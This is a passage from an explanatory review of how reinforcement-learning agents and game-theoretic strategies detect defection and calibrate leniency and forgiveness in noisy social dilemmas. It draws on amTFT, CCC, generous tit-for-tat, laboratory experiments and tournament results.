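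The joint totals are also weak evidence of retaliation. When one amTFT agent plays with a cooperator, the joint total falls by 2 points. If two amTFT agents made the same mistakes independently, it would fall by about 4, but it falls by 10. The agents may sometimes retaliate against each other's mistaken punishments, which would explain the extra loss. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true gap could be smaller, but rounding alone is unlikely to account for it. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, the joint total falls by 2 whether one or both agents use amTFT, but the scores are so small that rounding could hide a difference.

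In Coins, a defector earns 32 points against amTFT and 2 against another defector, while a partner that cooperates with amTFT earns 65. Some of the defector's gain against amTFT comes from leniency, since it can take coins until the total passes the limit. It also gets a new chance whenever amTFT finishes punishing and returns to cooperation.

### Judging by one's own rewards

The threshold that a CCC agent sets for its own total reward changes as the game goes on. To calculate it, Peysakhovich and Lerer have the agent simulate 32 games between two cooperators and 32 between a cooperator and a defector, all running alongside the real game. At each step the threshold is

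(1 − slack) × low cooperative total + slack × average exploited total.

The low cooperative total is a low percentile of what the agent would have earned by now in the games between cooperators. Using a low percentile allows for bad luck and for partners who cooperate in a slightly different way. The average exploited total is what the agent would have earned by now, on average, against a defector. Raising the slack, a number between 0 and 1, moves the threshold towards the average exploited total and makes the agent more lenient.

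In Fishery, Peysakhovich and Lerer used the tenth percentile and a slack of 0.05. Suppose that after 200 steps the tenth percentile is 90 points and an exploited cooperator would have 50. The threshold is then 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88 points. With only 32 simulated games, the tenth percentile is roughly the third-worst result, so it is a rather noisy estimate.

Comparing reward with a threshold was enough to tell cooperators from defectors in Fishery. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents and drew opponents from this pool at random for games of 1,000 steps, so the agents faced partners they had never trained with. A cooperator's reward mostly stayed above the threshold when its partner also cooperated, but fell below it after a short time when the partner defected. CCC agents soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully, kept cooperating with cooperators, and did well with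 each other. In Coins, CCC did about as well as agents that judge each move.

CCC has an advantage over amTFT in very long games because its allowance for bad luck grows. If both players cooperate, the agent's total reward exceeds the threshold by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the game, while random variation usually grows only with the square root of the length. False alarms therefore become rarer and eventually stop, whereas accumulated errors can still exceed amTFT's fixed limit. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if the partner always cooperates, both players earn the full average reward of cooperation in the long run.

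The growing allowance also benefits cheats. With a slack of 0.05, a careful cheat can keep doing the agent up to 5% of the damage that complete defection would do, for as long as the game lasts. Against an ideal amTFT agent with error-free estimates, a cheat could take only a fixed amount in total.

The proof also requires that early events have no permanent effect on a player's average reward. If an unlucky start can permanently lower a player's rewards, low rewards are weak evidence of how the partner is behaving. A CCC agent could also mistake a shortage of fish caused by a bad season on the lake for defection by its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that if such a hidden condition affects both players equally, the agent could monitor the difference or ratio between their rewards. This would help only if the agent could observe its partner's rewards.

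Switching too often between cooperating and punishing is also a problem when cooperation takes several steps. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's example, an agent cooperates by walking to the left side of a room and defects by walking to the right. If its reward hovers around the threshold, it could keep turning back and end up in the middle with nothing. Their remedy is a low threshold for starting punishment and a higher one for ending it, so that the agent stays with each policy for longer.

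### When rewards come late or seldom

The risky version of Pong shows the main weakness of judging a partner by results. In this version, a player who concedes a point loses 20 one time in ten, instead of losing 2 every time. Peysakhovich and Lerer used the same trained policies for both versions, so differences between an agent's scores in the two games come from the random rewards and how the agent's switching rule handles them.

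| Agent and game | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, ordinary Pong | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| CCC, risky Pong | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT, ordinary Pong | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| amTFT, risky Pong | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

CCC still cooperates well with itself in the risky game, but defectors can exploit it because it gets too little evidence of their defection. Its partner now earns 5.7 points more by defecting than by cooperating. A pure cooperator loses about 29 points to a defector in a risky game of 1,000 steps, so if the cooperator seldom scores, the defector must score about 15 times. On average, the cooperator is first penalized only the tenth time the defector scores. In about one game in five, none of the 15 scores brings a penalty, so the cooperator's rewards look the same as if its partner had cooperated throughout.

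The amTFT agent does not have to wait for a penalty, because it estimates the expected loss from a move when its partner makes it. Its difficulty is that the simulated loss from a conceded point, which was constant in ordinary Pong, now has a standard deviation of 6. amTFT loses less to defectors than in ordinary Pong but scores worse when paired with itself, which is consistent with it punishing more often whether or not its partner has defected.

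Which design is better therefore depends on the game. CCC suits games in which defection soon affects the agent's rewards, or in which the agent cannot see its partner's moves. amTFT suits games with delayed or irregular consequences, if the agent can see its partner's moves and has an accurate simulator and plenty of computing time. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to combine the two kinds of evidence, but they do not build such an agent.

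### Estimating how cooperative a partner is

Both amTFT and CCC switch between full cooperation and full defection. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, instead built an agent that estimates its partner's degree of cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1 and adjusts its own to match, with a small addition in the partner's favour.

The tests used two games. In Fruit Gathering, the players collect apples and can fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the map for 20 frames. Defecting mostly means firing often. In Apple-Pear, one player prefers apples and the other prefers pears. A cooperative player collects only its favourite fruit, while a defector collects either fruit whenever the reward exceeds the penalty for walking to it.

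Wang and colleagues trained one cooperative and one defecting policy for each player and mixed the two to produce intermediate policies. At a cooperation degree of 0.3, the probability of each action is 0.3 times its probability under the cooperative policy plus 0.7 times its probability under the defecting one. The degrees are only a ranking, so a player at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

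The detector is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items. It receives the recent states of the game and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues trained it only on full cooperators, labelled 1, and full defectors, labelled 0. When they tested it on the mixtures, its output rose almost linearly with the true degree of cooperation. The output also depends on how the agent is playing, so they fitted a separate linear correction for each of the agent's own policies.

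The training procedure also affects leniency. In Apple-Pear, Wang and colleagues weighted errors on defectors twice as heavily as errors on cooperators. An ideal network trained this way on equal numbers of each would rate a perfectly ambiguous sequence at one third instead of one half, making it more likely to classify a partner as a defector. The straight-line correction may undo some of this shift.

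A single reading can be wrong, so in Fruit Gathering the agent smooths its readings. At each step it keeps 98% of its previous estimate and adds 2% of the latest reading, which the detector bases on the last 50 states. If the errors in the readings were independent, smoothing would reduce the typical error to a tenth of its size. But successive windows share 49 of their 50 states, so their errors are similar and smoothing must reduce the error by less than that.

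Smoothing delays the agent's response. If a partner switches from cooperation to defection and the detector registers this at once, the estimate takes about 34 steps to cover half of the change and about 114 to cover 90%. In practice the detector takes longer, because its window still contains the old behaviour. Apple-Pear episodes last at most 100 steps and a few moves are enough to be informative, so the agent uses each reading without smoothing in that game.

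Wang and colleagues tested the agent against partners that switched between full cooperation and full defection every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering and every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear. In both games the agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, and the pair's joint reward was higher than if the agent had always defected. The agent's estimates were less accurate when the partner switched more often, because the partner could switch again before the agent had adjusted. When the partner switched every 100 steps in Fruit Gathering, the smoothing alone would prevent the estimate from fully catching up.

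Two copies of the agent reached full cooperation from every combination of starting policies, including mutual defection. In Apple-Pear, the detector sometimes mistakes a defector for a cooperator, because a player next to its favourite fruit will take it whether it is cooperating or defecting. The defector's partner then cooperates more, which helps the pair reach full cooperation. Agents took longer in Fruit Gathering because they had to stop firing before either would look cooperative.

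All these partners were mixtures of the two policies the detector had trained on. The experiments do not test a partner from a separate training run that cooperates in its own way, which is the kind of partner that makes Grim trigger fail in Coins. A detector that has learned to associate cooperation with one style of play could easily make the same mistake.

### Inferring what the partner meant

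None of these agents considers whether a harmful move was an accident. In *Accident or Intention* (2006), Au and Nau proposed a way to do this for the noisy prisoner's dilemma. Their program learns regular patterns in its partner's responses, such as always cooperating after mutual cooperation. If the partner breaks a pattern, the program provisionally treats the move as an accident. If the change persists over the next few moves, the program concludes that the partner has changed its strategy and learns a new pattern.

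Au and Nau entered several versions in a noisy tournament with 165 programs, and most of these versions finished in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs that each had a large team of helpers giving it points. In *Symbolic noise detection in the noisy iterated chicken game*, Au, Kraus and Nau (2007) later turned the detector into a component that can be added to any existing strategy, and tested it with several dozen strategies in two other games.

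The method works best with a predictable partner. A partner that forgives a random third of defections has no fixed response to them, so the program can't distinguish an accident from ordinary behaviour in those rounds. Waiting also lets a partner that really has changed defect a few times without punishment.

Mahadew and Shock replace the fixed waiting period with a probability. Their agent treats the partner's intention as hidden and the observed move as an unreliable sign of it. Let g be the probability, judged before the move, that the partner means to cooperate. If the partner then defects, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the defection was an accident:

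εg / [εg + (1 − ε)(1 − g)].

The top of the fraction is the chance that the partner meant to cooperate and slipped. The bottom adds the chance that it meant to defect and succeeded. With an error rate ε of 0.1 and g = 0.95, the result is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or 0.68, so the defection was probably an accident. With g = 0.8, it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31, so the defection was probably deliberate. The agent interprets the same move differently depending on the partner's history. If the partner with g = 0.95 defects twice in a row, and the same intention lay behind both moves, the probability that both were accidents is only 0.19.

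An accident is the more likely explanation exactly when g is greater than 1 − ε, which means that the partner must be less likely to turn hostile than to slip. At first sight more noise should make agents more forgiving, since it lowers the required g. But the agents must learn g from play, and noise lowers that too. Mahadew and Shock measured what pairs of agents had learned to expect after mutual cooperation by round 500:

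| Error rate | g needed to excuse one defection | g learned | Chance of five cooperative intentions in a row (g⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.954 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.907 | 0.61 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.761 | 0.26 |

The agents narrowly met the condition at error rates of 5% and 10% but clearly missed it at 15%. After any round in which one player had meant to defect, the learned value was too low at all three rates.

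The agents in these matches looked five rounds ahead, so Mahadew and Shock also derive a condition for several rounds at once. It compares a partner that meant to cooperate in all h rounds with one that meant to defect in all of them. The agent attributes the observed defections to accident if their number is no more than

½ × [h + ln(gʰ/(1 − gʰ)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)],

rounded down. Without the logarithms the agent would excuse up to half of the moves. The fraction adjusts this for the agent's trust in its partner: it divides the odds of lasting good intentions, on a logarithmic scale, by the strength of the evidence in a single move. With ε = 0.1 and g = 0.907, the expression comes to 2.6, so the agent excuses two defections in five rounds.

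The threshold is also two at the other error rates. Even at 15%, an honest partner would exceed it only 2.7% of the time, and a thoroughly hostile one would stay within it just as rarely. So the agents could still tell accidents from hostility when cooperation collapsed, but the figure in the last column of the table had changed. At 15%, the partner is unlikely to intend cooperation for five rounds in a row, and the agent expects this and defects.

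The last column is also very close to how often both players actually cooperated (80%, 60% and 25%). Mahadew and Shock caution that three points cannot establish the relationship. The comparison is also partly circular, because the agents learned g during the same matches in which it is supposed to explain cooperation.

### How much depends on what the agents expect at first

The agents began these matches with no expectations about how a partner responds. Mahadew and Shock repeated the matches with agents that expected reciprocity from the start, and with agents that expected defection. The table gives the share of rounds in which both players cooperated. The last column shows the highest share possible if neither player ever meant to defect.

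| Error rate | No expectation | Expecting reciprocity | Expecting defection | Limit set by errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 87% | 89% | 90% |
| 10% | 62% | 80% | 71% | 81% |
| 15% | 26% | 71% | 14% | 72% |

Agents that expected reciprocity came within a few percentage points of the limit at every error rate, and the collapse at 15% disappeared. Two agents that infer each other's intentions can therefore avoid a feud at this level of noise, but they are likely to start one if they have to learn from scratch that their partner reciprocates, because early accidents then strongly influence what they learn. Mahadew and Shock did not test whether agents that expect reciprocity are easier for a cheat to exploit.

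The benefit of inferring intentions is otherwise modest. Mahadew and Shock compared their agent with a similar one that takes every move at face value. When each agent was paired with its own type, the one that infers intentions cooperated more at low noise but less once noise exceeded 10%, while the simpler agent's cooperation declined gradually. In the main matches against tit-for-tat, the agent that infers intentions kept an advantage at all but the highest noise. In the tuning matches, however, the selected versions of the two agents scored 2.78 and 2.77 points a round at an error rate of 5%, and both scored 2.57 at 10%.

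Against win-stay, lose-shift, excusing defections was a slight handicap. Both agents learned to exploit that strategy, but the simpler one learned sooner. In the Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, inferring intentions made little difference, and neither type of agent collapsed.

These agents calculate probabilities exactly instead of using deep reinforcement learning, which is possible because the game has only four combinations of intentions after the opening. They also had the true error rate, which the simpler agents lacked, so the comparison is somewhat uneven. An agent playing Coins would have to estimate its partner's error rate, and it would first need a way to recognise an intention in a series of steps across a board.

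### Disagreement about what is fair

A partner may also depart from the agent's cooperative policy on purpose without trying to cheat. This can happen when the players gain unequally from cooperation and have learned different ideas of a fair division. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players choosing between concerts. If both choose Bach, one receives 4 and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each receives 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach gives the higher total, but Stravinsky is better for the player who gets less.

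An amTFT agent can learn either standard, depending on which measure of the players' joint welfare the designer trains its cooperative policy to maximise. In the concert game, for example, two agents trained on different measures keep making different choices and earn nothing, but neither classifies the other as a defector.

In a modified version of Coins, an amTFT agent trained to maximise the joint total and a partner concerned with equality punish each other. Some coins require both players to step on them together. These bring the highest joint total but favour one player. Other coins belong to a single player. The partner expects the disadvantaged player to take one of its own coins sometimes, and the amTFT agent counts some of these moves as defections. More accurate simulations would not prevent this, since the partner really does gain by departing from the policy that maximises the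 total.

Stastny and colleagues propose a modified agent, amTFT(W), where W is a set of welfare measures that the agent accepts as reasonable. The agent starts with one of them and makes its decisions in this order:

1. It checks whether its partner's behaviour fits a different welfare measure. If so, the agent draws a new measure from its set and does not punish.
2. Otherwise it checks for defection as an ordinary amTFT agent would, and punishes if it finds any.

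In the concert game, pairs of these agents came close to the best available outcomes and failed to coordinate only when their sets had no measure in common. Scores in the modified Coins game also improved considerably when at least one agent was flexible. Stastny and colleagues assumed that each agent knows its partner's rewards exactly, which makes it much easier to recognise that the partner has a different idea of fairness.

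An agent that is lenient in this way, accepting both the highest total and a more equal division, will end up with the equal division whenever its partner accepts nothing else, even if the lenient agent would have done better under the highest total. A selfish designer could therefore build an agent that accepts only the standard that suits it. Against such a partner, the lenient agent still does at least as well as it would by insisting on its own standard, because insisting would leave the two without an agreement.

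## How much forgiveness is safe

An agent that has registered a defection must still choose whether to punish it. Two variants of tit-for-tat show how forgiveness at this stage differs from leniency. Tit-for-two-tats is lenient because it defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Generous tit-for-tat is forgiving because it registers every defection but leaves a random share q of them unpunished.

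The difference matters most when the partner tries to exploit forgiveness. A partner that recognises tit-for-two-tats can defect in every other round without being punished, earning an average of 4 points a round instead of 3. No schedule of defections is sure to escape punishment by generous tit-for-tat, because the partner cannot predict which defections will be forgiven. Whether defecting raises the partner's average score depends on q.

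### The ceiling

In the donation game, cooperating with a reactive player pays only if p − q exceeds c/b. Generous tit-for-tat has p = 1, so its forgiveness must satisfy

q < 1 − c/b.

An agent can forgive up to two thirds of defections if b = 3 and c = 1, but only up to half if b is twice c.

When an agent forgives exactly as much as the ceiling allows, the expected punishment equals the gain from defecting. Wolfe and Plotkin point out that the partner's long-run payoff is then the same whatever strategy the partner plays. To give its partner a reason to cooperate, the agent has to forgive somewhat less.

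Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published a general formula in 1992, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to define generous tit-for-tat:

q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term rules out one way of exploiting the agent. In the first, a partner defects once and then cooperates again, gaining T − R but losing R − S in the next round with probability 1 − q. In the second, a partner always defects, receiving T in a share q of rounds and P in the rest, and its average payoff must not exceed R. In the donation game both terms equal 1 − c/b. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 the first is 1/3 and the second 1/2, so the limit on q is 1/3.

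The formula applies when the partner values the next round as much as the present one. If the game continues with probability δ, the expected punishment is multiplied by δ. At δ = 0.9, the limit on forgiveness for the same payoffs falls from 0.33 to 0.26.

### What a little forgiveness buys

Suppose Ann defects by mistake and both she and Ben play generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3. Ben retaliates with probability 2/3. If he does, Ann retaliates in turn with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of retaliations is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2.

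Let q′ be the probability that a player cooperates after a defection, errors included. The player either forgives and cooperates as intended, with probability q(1 − ε), or intends to punish but cooperates by mistake, with probability (1 − q)ε, so q′ = q + ε(1 − 2q). Players respond to cooperation by defecting with probability ε, and to defection by cooperating with probability q′. In the long run, these two changes are equally frequent, so players cooperate in a fraction q′/(q′ + ε) of rounds.

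| Forgiveness q | Retaliations per error | Cooperation at ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | No limit | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 91.5% | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 95.4% | 82.1% | 72.2% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 97.1% | 87.5% | 78.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 98.0% | 90.9% | 83.3% |
| 1 (always cooperate) | 0 | 99.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

The second column leaves out further errors during the feud. When errors are rare, a small amount of forgiveness gives most of the benefit. At an error rate of 1%, forgiving one defection in ten raises cooperation from 50% to over 91%, and forgiving one in three adds less than 6 percentage points more. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and q = 1/3, each player averages 2.97 points a round at 1% noise and 2.86 at 5%, compared with 2.25 for tit-for-tat.

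### Noise lowers the ceiling

Errors also weaken the link between what a partner does and what it gets back. An agent that means to punish sometimes cooperates by accident, and one that means to reward sometimes defects. The difference between its response to cooperation and its response to defection shrinks from 1 − q to (1 − 2ε)(1 − q). That difference must still exceed c/b, so the ceiling becomes

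q < 1 − (c/b)/(1 − 2ε).

The formula omits the partner's own slips because they reduce the cost of trying to cooperate and the return on it by the same proportion. If the agent also misreads its partner's moves at some rate, the difference shrinks again. Wolfe and Plotkin express the same ceiling by counting errors as part of the strategy, which puts generous tit-for-tat at (1 − ε, 1 − c/b − ε). Their theorem about this strategy requires c/b < 1 − 2ε. When there is too much noise to meet that condition, even a tit-for-tat player that never forgives gives its partner no reason to cooperate.

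The table applies the formula to a donation game in which b is twice c. The second column gives the forgiveness two players would need to cooperate in 90% of rounds.

| Error rate ε | q needed for 90% cooperation | Ceiling on q | Cooperation at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.49 | 98% |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 90% |
| 10% | 1 | 0.38 | 80% |
| 15% | Impossible | 0.29 | 70% |
| 25% | Impossible | 0 | 50% |

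As noise increases, a pair needs more forgiveness to keep cooperating, but the amount that is safe falls. At 1% noise, the q a pair needs is well below the highest safe q. At 5% that margin is gone, and at 10% a pair could reach 90% cooperation only by forgiving everything, which any selfish partner would exploit.

With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the familiar value of q = 1/3 is the limit without noise, so any noise makes it slightly too generous. By a similar calculation, the limit is about 0.33 for an error rate of 1%, 0.29 for 5%, 0.23 for 10%, and zero for about 22%. When errors are rare, q = 1/3 is only slightly above the limit, and a partner would have to be quite sophisticated to discover this, but a learning agent trained for long enough against a fixed opponent may well do so.

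### What people do

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated donation games in a laboratory at Harvard. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average, and then players changed partners. In the main treatments the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. The ratio of b to c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4, depending on the treatment. Two further treatments at the highest ratio used error rates of 1/16 and zero.

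The ceiling explains why cooperation could not be sustained at the lowest ratio. With this much noise and this chance of stopping, even full retaliation returns only 7/8 × 3/4 = 0.66 of b for each cooperative move, and at a ratio of 1.5 cooperating costs 0.67 of b. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that permanent defection is the only equilibrium in that treatment. At ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4, the ceilings on q are 0.24, 0.39 and 0.62.

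Players cooperated 32% of the time at the lowest ratio and 49–61% in the noisy treatments where a cooperative equilibrium existed. Noise did not always reduce cooperation. At the highest ratio, players cooperated 78% of the time without errors and 82% with an error rate of 1/16, but only 59% at a rate of 1/8.

The players were mainly lenient. In the treatments that supported cooperation, they cooperated in 63–77% of rounds immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without errors. Forgiveness increased less clearly. After cooperation had broken down, formerly cooperative players who had begun to defect went back to cooperating in 18–33% of rounds, compared with 6–28% without errors.

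A player who forgave each defection at least 63% of the time would be well above the ceiling at ratios of 2 and 2.5. People could safely forgive a first defection that often because they were less forgiving of a second. The most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-two-tats, a version that punishes twice after two defections, and forms of Grim trigger that wait for two or three defections before defecting permanently. Few people played tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, although the experimenters had chosen the payoffs at the highest ratio to make win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium.

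Where cooperation was sustainable, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. All of the successful strategies were lenient and many, but not all, were forgiving, so the experiment supports leniency more strongly than forgiveness. The length of the games may be part of the reason, since players with only a few rounds left have little time to make up what they lose by offering peace. No single strategy accounted for more than 30% of play in any treatment, and a substantial number of people always defected, even where this paid badly.

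Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 as part of a project on the replicability of laboratory economics. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as successful, meaning it found a significant effect in the same direction. A replication can meet that criterion without reproducing the individual percentages.

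### What wins tournaments

The people in the laboratory played against others much like themselves. Computer tournaments test a strategy against a wider range of opponents, including some written to exploit forgiveness. Glynatsi and colleagues ran 11,400 rounds of random tournaments with strategies from a library of 195, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each round drew between 3 and 195 strategies and a match length of up to 200 turns, then ran the same strategies with and without noise, and with and without a fixed match length. Their main analysis of noise covers 1,150 fixed-length tournaments in which at most 10% of moves were reversed.

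The results seem to count against forgiveness. Glynatsi and colleagues scaled each strategy's rank from 0 for first place to 1 for last, and fitted a linear regression on features of its play. One feature was how often a strategy cooperated after it had cooperated and its opponent had defected. Always cooperating in this situation, rather than never, was associated with a rank worse by 0.30 in standard tournaments, 0.06 in noisy ones, 0.41 in those of uncertain length, and 0.29 in those with both noise and uncertain length.

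However, the winners' rates of cooperation after such a betrayal cluster around one half. Some winners of tournaments without noise never forgave, but no such group appears among the winners of noisy tournaments of fixed length. The two findings are compatible because a straight line cannot show that an intermediate rate of forgiveness is best. If forgiving half the time is good and always forgiving is terrible, the fitted line will still show performance falling as forgiveness rises. The much smaller slope under noise fits the idea that errors make forgiveness more useful.

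Winners also rarely cooperated after both players had defected. They were more willing to cooperate after an opponent had defected while they cooperated. Generous tit-for-tat ignores its own last move, so it cooperates with the same probability q in both situations. Cooperating after mutual defection loses points against opponents that keep defecting, and a large library contains many of them.

Generous tit-for-tat is not among the fifteen best strategies in the noisy tournaments. DBS, Au and Nau's program for distinguishing accidental moves from intentional ones, ranks highest. Its median rank of zero means that it came first in at least half of the tournaments it entered. Omega tit-for-tat, which cooperates when it detects that the players are stuck alternating, is also near the top. Unlike a strategy with a fixed q, both programs can forgive selectively.

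Prober 3 and Hard Prober were among the five best strategies in matches that combined noise with an uncertain length. They open with defections to test whether the opponent retaliates, and they keep defecting if it does not. Their success is direct evidence that excessive tolerance gets exploited, though it comes from only 117 tournaments. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that tit-for-two-tats and its more tolerant variants do badly because they tolerate too many defections. Tit-for-two-tats did well among Harvard's volunteers, but they met each partner only once, for about eight rounds, and had no chance to study a program's weaknesses.

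Rank is also an imperfect guide for someone building an agent. A strategy can rise in a tournament by lowering its opponents' scores, whereas a conditional cooperator is supposed to earn a good payoff for itself. The correlations with score have the same sign as those with rank but are weaker.

### Axelrod's tournament with noise

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of all 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times without noise. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. Borufsen's entry behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation, and every 25 turns it checks whether its opponent looks random or hostile.

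When Knight and colleagues reran the tournament with 1% of moves reversed, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat lost its lead. Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. The winner cooperated 61% of the time, less than the average entrant, while tit-for-tat cooperated 70% of the time. The rerun confirms that a little noise removes tit-for-tat's advantage, but it does not show that the most forgiving programs benefit. Knight and colleagues also caution that the comparison is unfair to the original programmers, many of whom would have built in some protection against errors if the rules had mentioned them.

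A second comparison includes generous tit-for-tat itself. Knight and colleagues added the entrants from Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin's later tournament to Axelrod's field, without noise. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.33 came third with 2.819 points a round, and tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.812. In this mostly cooperative field, forgiving a third of defections did not lower the score, even though none of the defections were accidental. This is a mild test, because the field contains few of the sophisticated exploiters found in larger libraries.

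### Forgiving by degrees

The ceiling can be applied to the games that deep reinforcement learning agents play by treating a whole stretch of cooperative or defecting play as a single move. The four payoffs then come from Lerer and Peysakhovich's match scores. In Coins, a defector gets 109 against a cooperator, two cooperators get 68 each, two defectors get 2 each, and an exploited cooperator gets −56. The general formula gives a limit of 0.62. In the Pong Player's Dilemma, the scores in the same order are about 13, −1, −7 and −25, and the limit is 0.30. An agent can therefore safely forgive about twice as often in Coins as in Pong. These limits are rough because the Pong scores are small whole numbers and the calculation assumes that the agent recognises every stretch of defection.

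Wang and colleagues chose a different form of forgiveness. Their agent estimates how much its partner is cooperating, then cooperates slightly more than that. They call this surplus the reciprocation level.

The surplus lets two defecting agents return to cooperation. Suppose it is 0.05 (an invented value) and both agents start at zero with perfect detectors. Each reads 0 and plays 0.05, then reads 0.05 and plays 0.10, and after twenty readings both cooperate fully. If the agents smooth their estimates as Wang and colleagues' agents do in Fruit Gathering, each step adds only 2% of the surplus, so the climb takes about 950 steps. Agents that copied each other exactly, with no surplus, would stay at zero. If one started as a cooperator and the other as a defector, exact copying without smoothing would make them swap roles forever, like two tit-for-tat players after an error. With smoothing,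 both would settle at one half.

A detector that reads too low offsets the surplus. If each reading falls 0.03 below the truth, a surplus of 0.05 still raises cooperation by 0.02 at each exchange. If each reading falls 0.07 below, cooperation drops by 0.02 at each exchange, and two agents that began as full cooperators end up as defectors. The surplus must therefore be larger than the detector's downward bias. An error proportional to the true value causes a subtler failure. If a detector reads 90% of the partner's actual degree of cooperation, a pair with a surplus of 0.05 settles at 0.5, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5. The pair would need a surplus of 0.1 to reach full cooperation.

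Wang and colleagues' pairs reached full cooperation from all four starting combinations, so the surplus was evidently large enough to outweigh any downward bias in their games. It might not be large enough with a separately trained partner, whose unfamiliar style could lower the readings by much more.

Against a partner that always defects, the agent settles at a degree of cooperation equal to the surplus. With a surplus of 0.05, the defecting policy has 95% of the weight in the mixture that sets the agent's action probabilities. If rewards vary in proportion to the mixture, the agent loses about 5% as much as a full cooperator would. Wang and colleagues say more generally that an agent with a low reciprocation level loses little when its partner does not cooperate at all.

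### Steady small cheating

A partner that cooperates almost fully is the harder case. No agent can cooperate at a degree above 1, so when the surplus is 0.05, Wang and colleagues' rule returns full cooperation to any partner at 0.95 or higher. A partner can therefore defect 5% of the time throughout the game and lose nothing, which gives two selfish designers each a reason to build agents that do so.

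Generous tit-for-tat is less vulnerable because it punishes some defections however often its partner cooperates. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3, the partner saves 1 by each defection and loses 2 on average from the punishment. It therefore loses by defecting, whether it does so once in a hundred rounds or in every round. In the plain donation game, fixed forgiveness below the ceiling does not reward occasional defection.

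Punishment is a weaker deterrent when the gain from defecting varies, as it does in most board games. If an agent forgives a fixed share q of defections, a defection is profitable on average whenever it gains the partner more than (1 − q) times the loss from being punished. The partner can therefore cooperate in ordinary situations and defect only when the gain is unusually large. A limit on q calculated from average payoffs does not prevent this.

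Another reply is to let the generosity depend on how the partner responds to it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) tests this in a game for four agents. Each agent moves around its own room collecting coloured coins. An agent that picks up a coin of another agent's colour loses 1 point and gives that agent 2, so c/b is one half. In the bilateral version, the agents form two pairs, and the members of each pair can help each other. In the circular version, each agent can help only the next one in a ring, so it can't directly repay the agent that helped it. The paper's agents keep a graph of who has helped whom and apply a form of tit-for-tat to it.

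Le Gléau and colleagues' rule contains a close counterpart to q, which they call an incentive. If the incentive is r and the partner's degree of cooperation is x, the agent moves gradually towards a degree of r + (1 − r)x. It therefore comes to cooperate fully with a full cooperator and to degree r with a complete defector, just as generous tit-for-tat does on average. They compared a constant incentive of 0.3 with an adaptive one that starts at 0.3, rises when the partner gives more than the agent and falls when it gives less. A third variant uses the adaptive incentive and adds 0.3 to it with probability 0.1.

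The table shows their results as bilateral and circular scores, multiplied by 100. The last two columns are four-player versions of IncentC and Safety.

| Incentive | Joint reward | Partner's gain from cooperating | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 66.7 / 64.5 | 2.1 / 2.9 | −6.6 / −6.9 |
| Adaptive | 62.7 / 61.3 | 14.7 / 13.3 | 0.6 / 1.3 |
| Adaptive with random additions | 62.8 / 64.9 | 14.5 / 14.5 | −0.4 / 0.3 |

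An incentive of 0.3 is below the ceiling of 0.5, so a partner should still do better by cooperating, though the theory predicts only 40% of the reward for cooperating that strict tit-for-tat would provide. The measured gain was even smaller, and a margin of about 4 either way makes it hard to distinguish from zero. Making the incentive adaptive restored the partner's reason to cooperate and almost eliminated the agent's losses to defectors. Under the published rule, a partner that defects completely reduces the incentive to zero within about five updates. A partner that consistently gives slightly less than it receives also lowers the incentive, so small-scale cheating no longer goes unpunished.

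The adaptive agents earned slightly less together. Le Gléau and colleagues say the random additions recovered this loss, but the figures show a recovery only in the circular game, and each figure comes from three runs with margins of 1 to 4 points. In principle, random additions can restart cooperation after two agents have both used up their incentives. At that point neither gives more than it receives, and nothing else in the rule would get them cooperating again.

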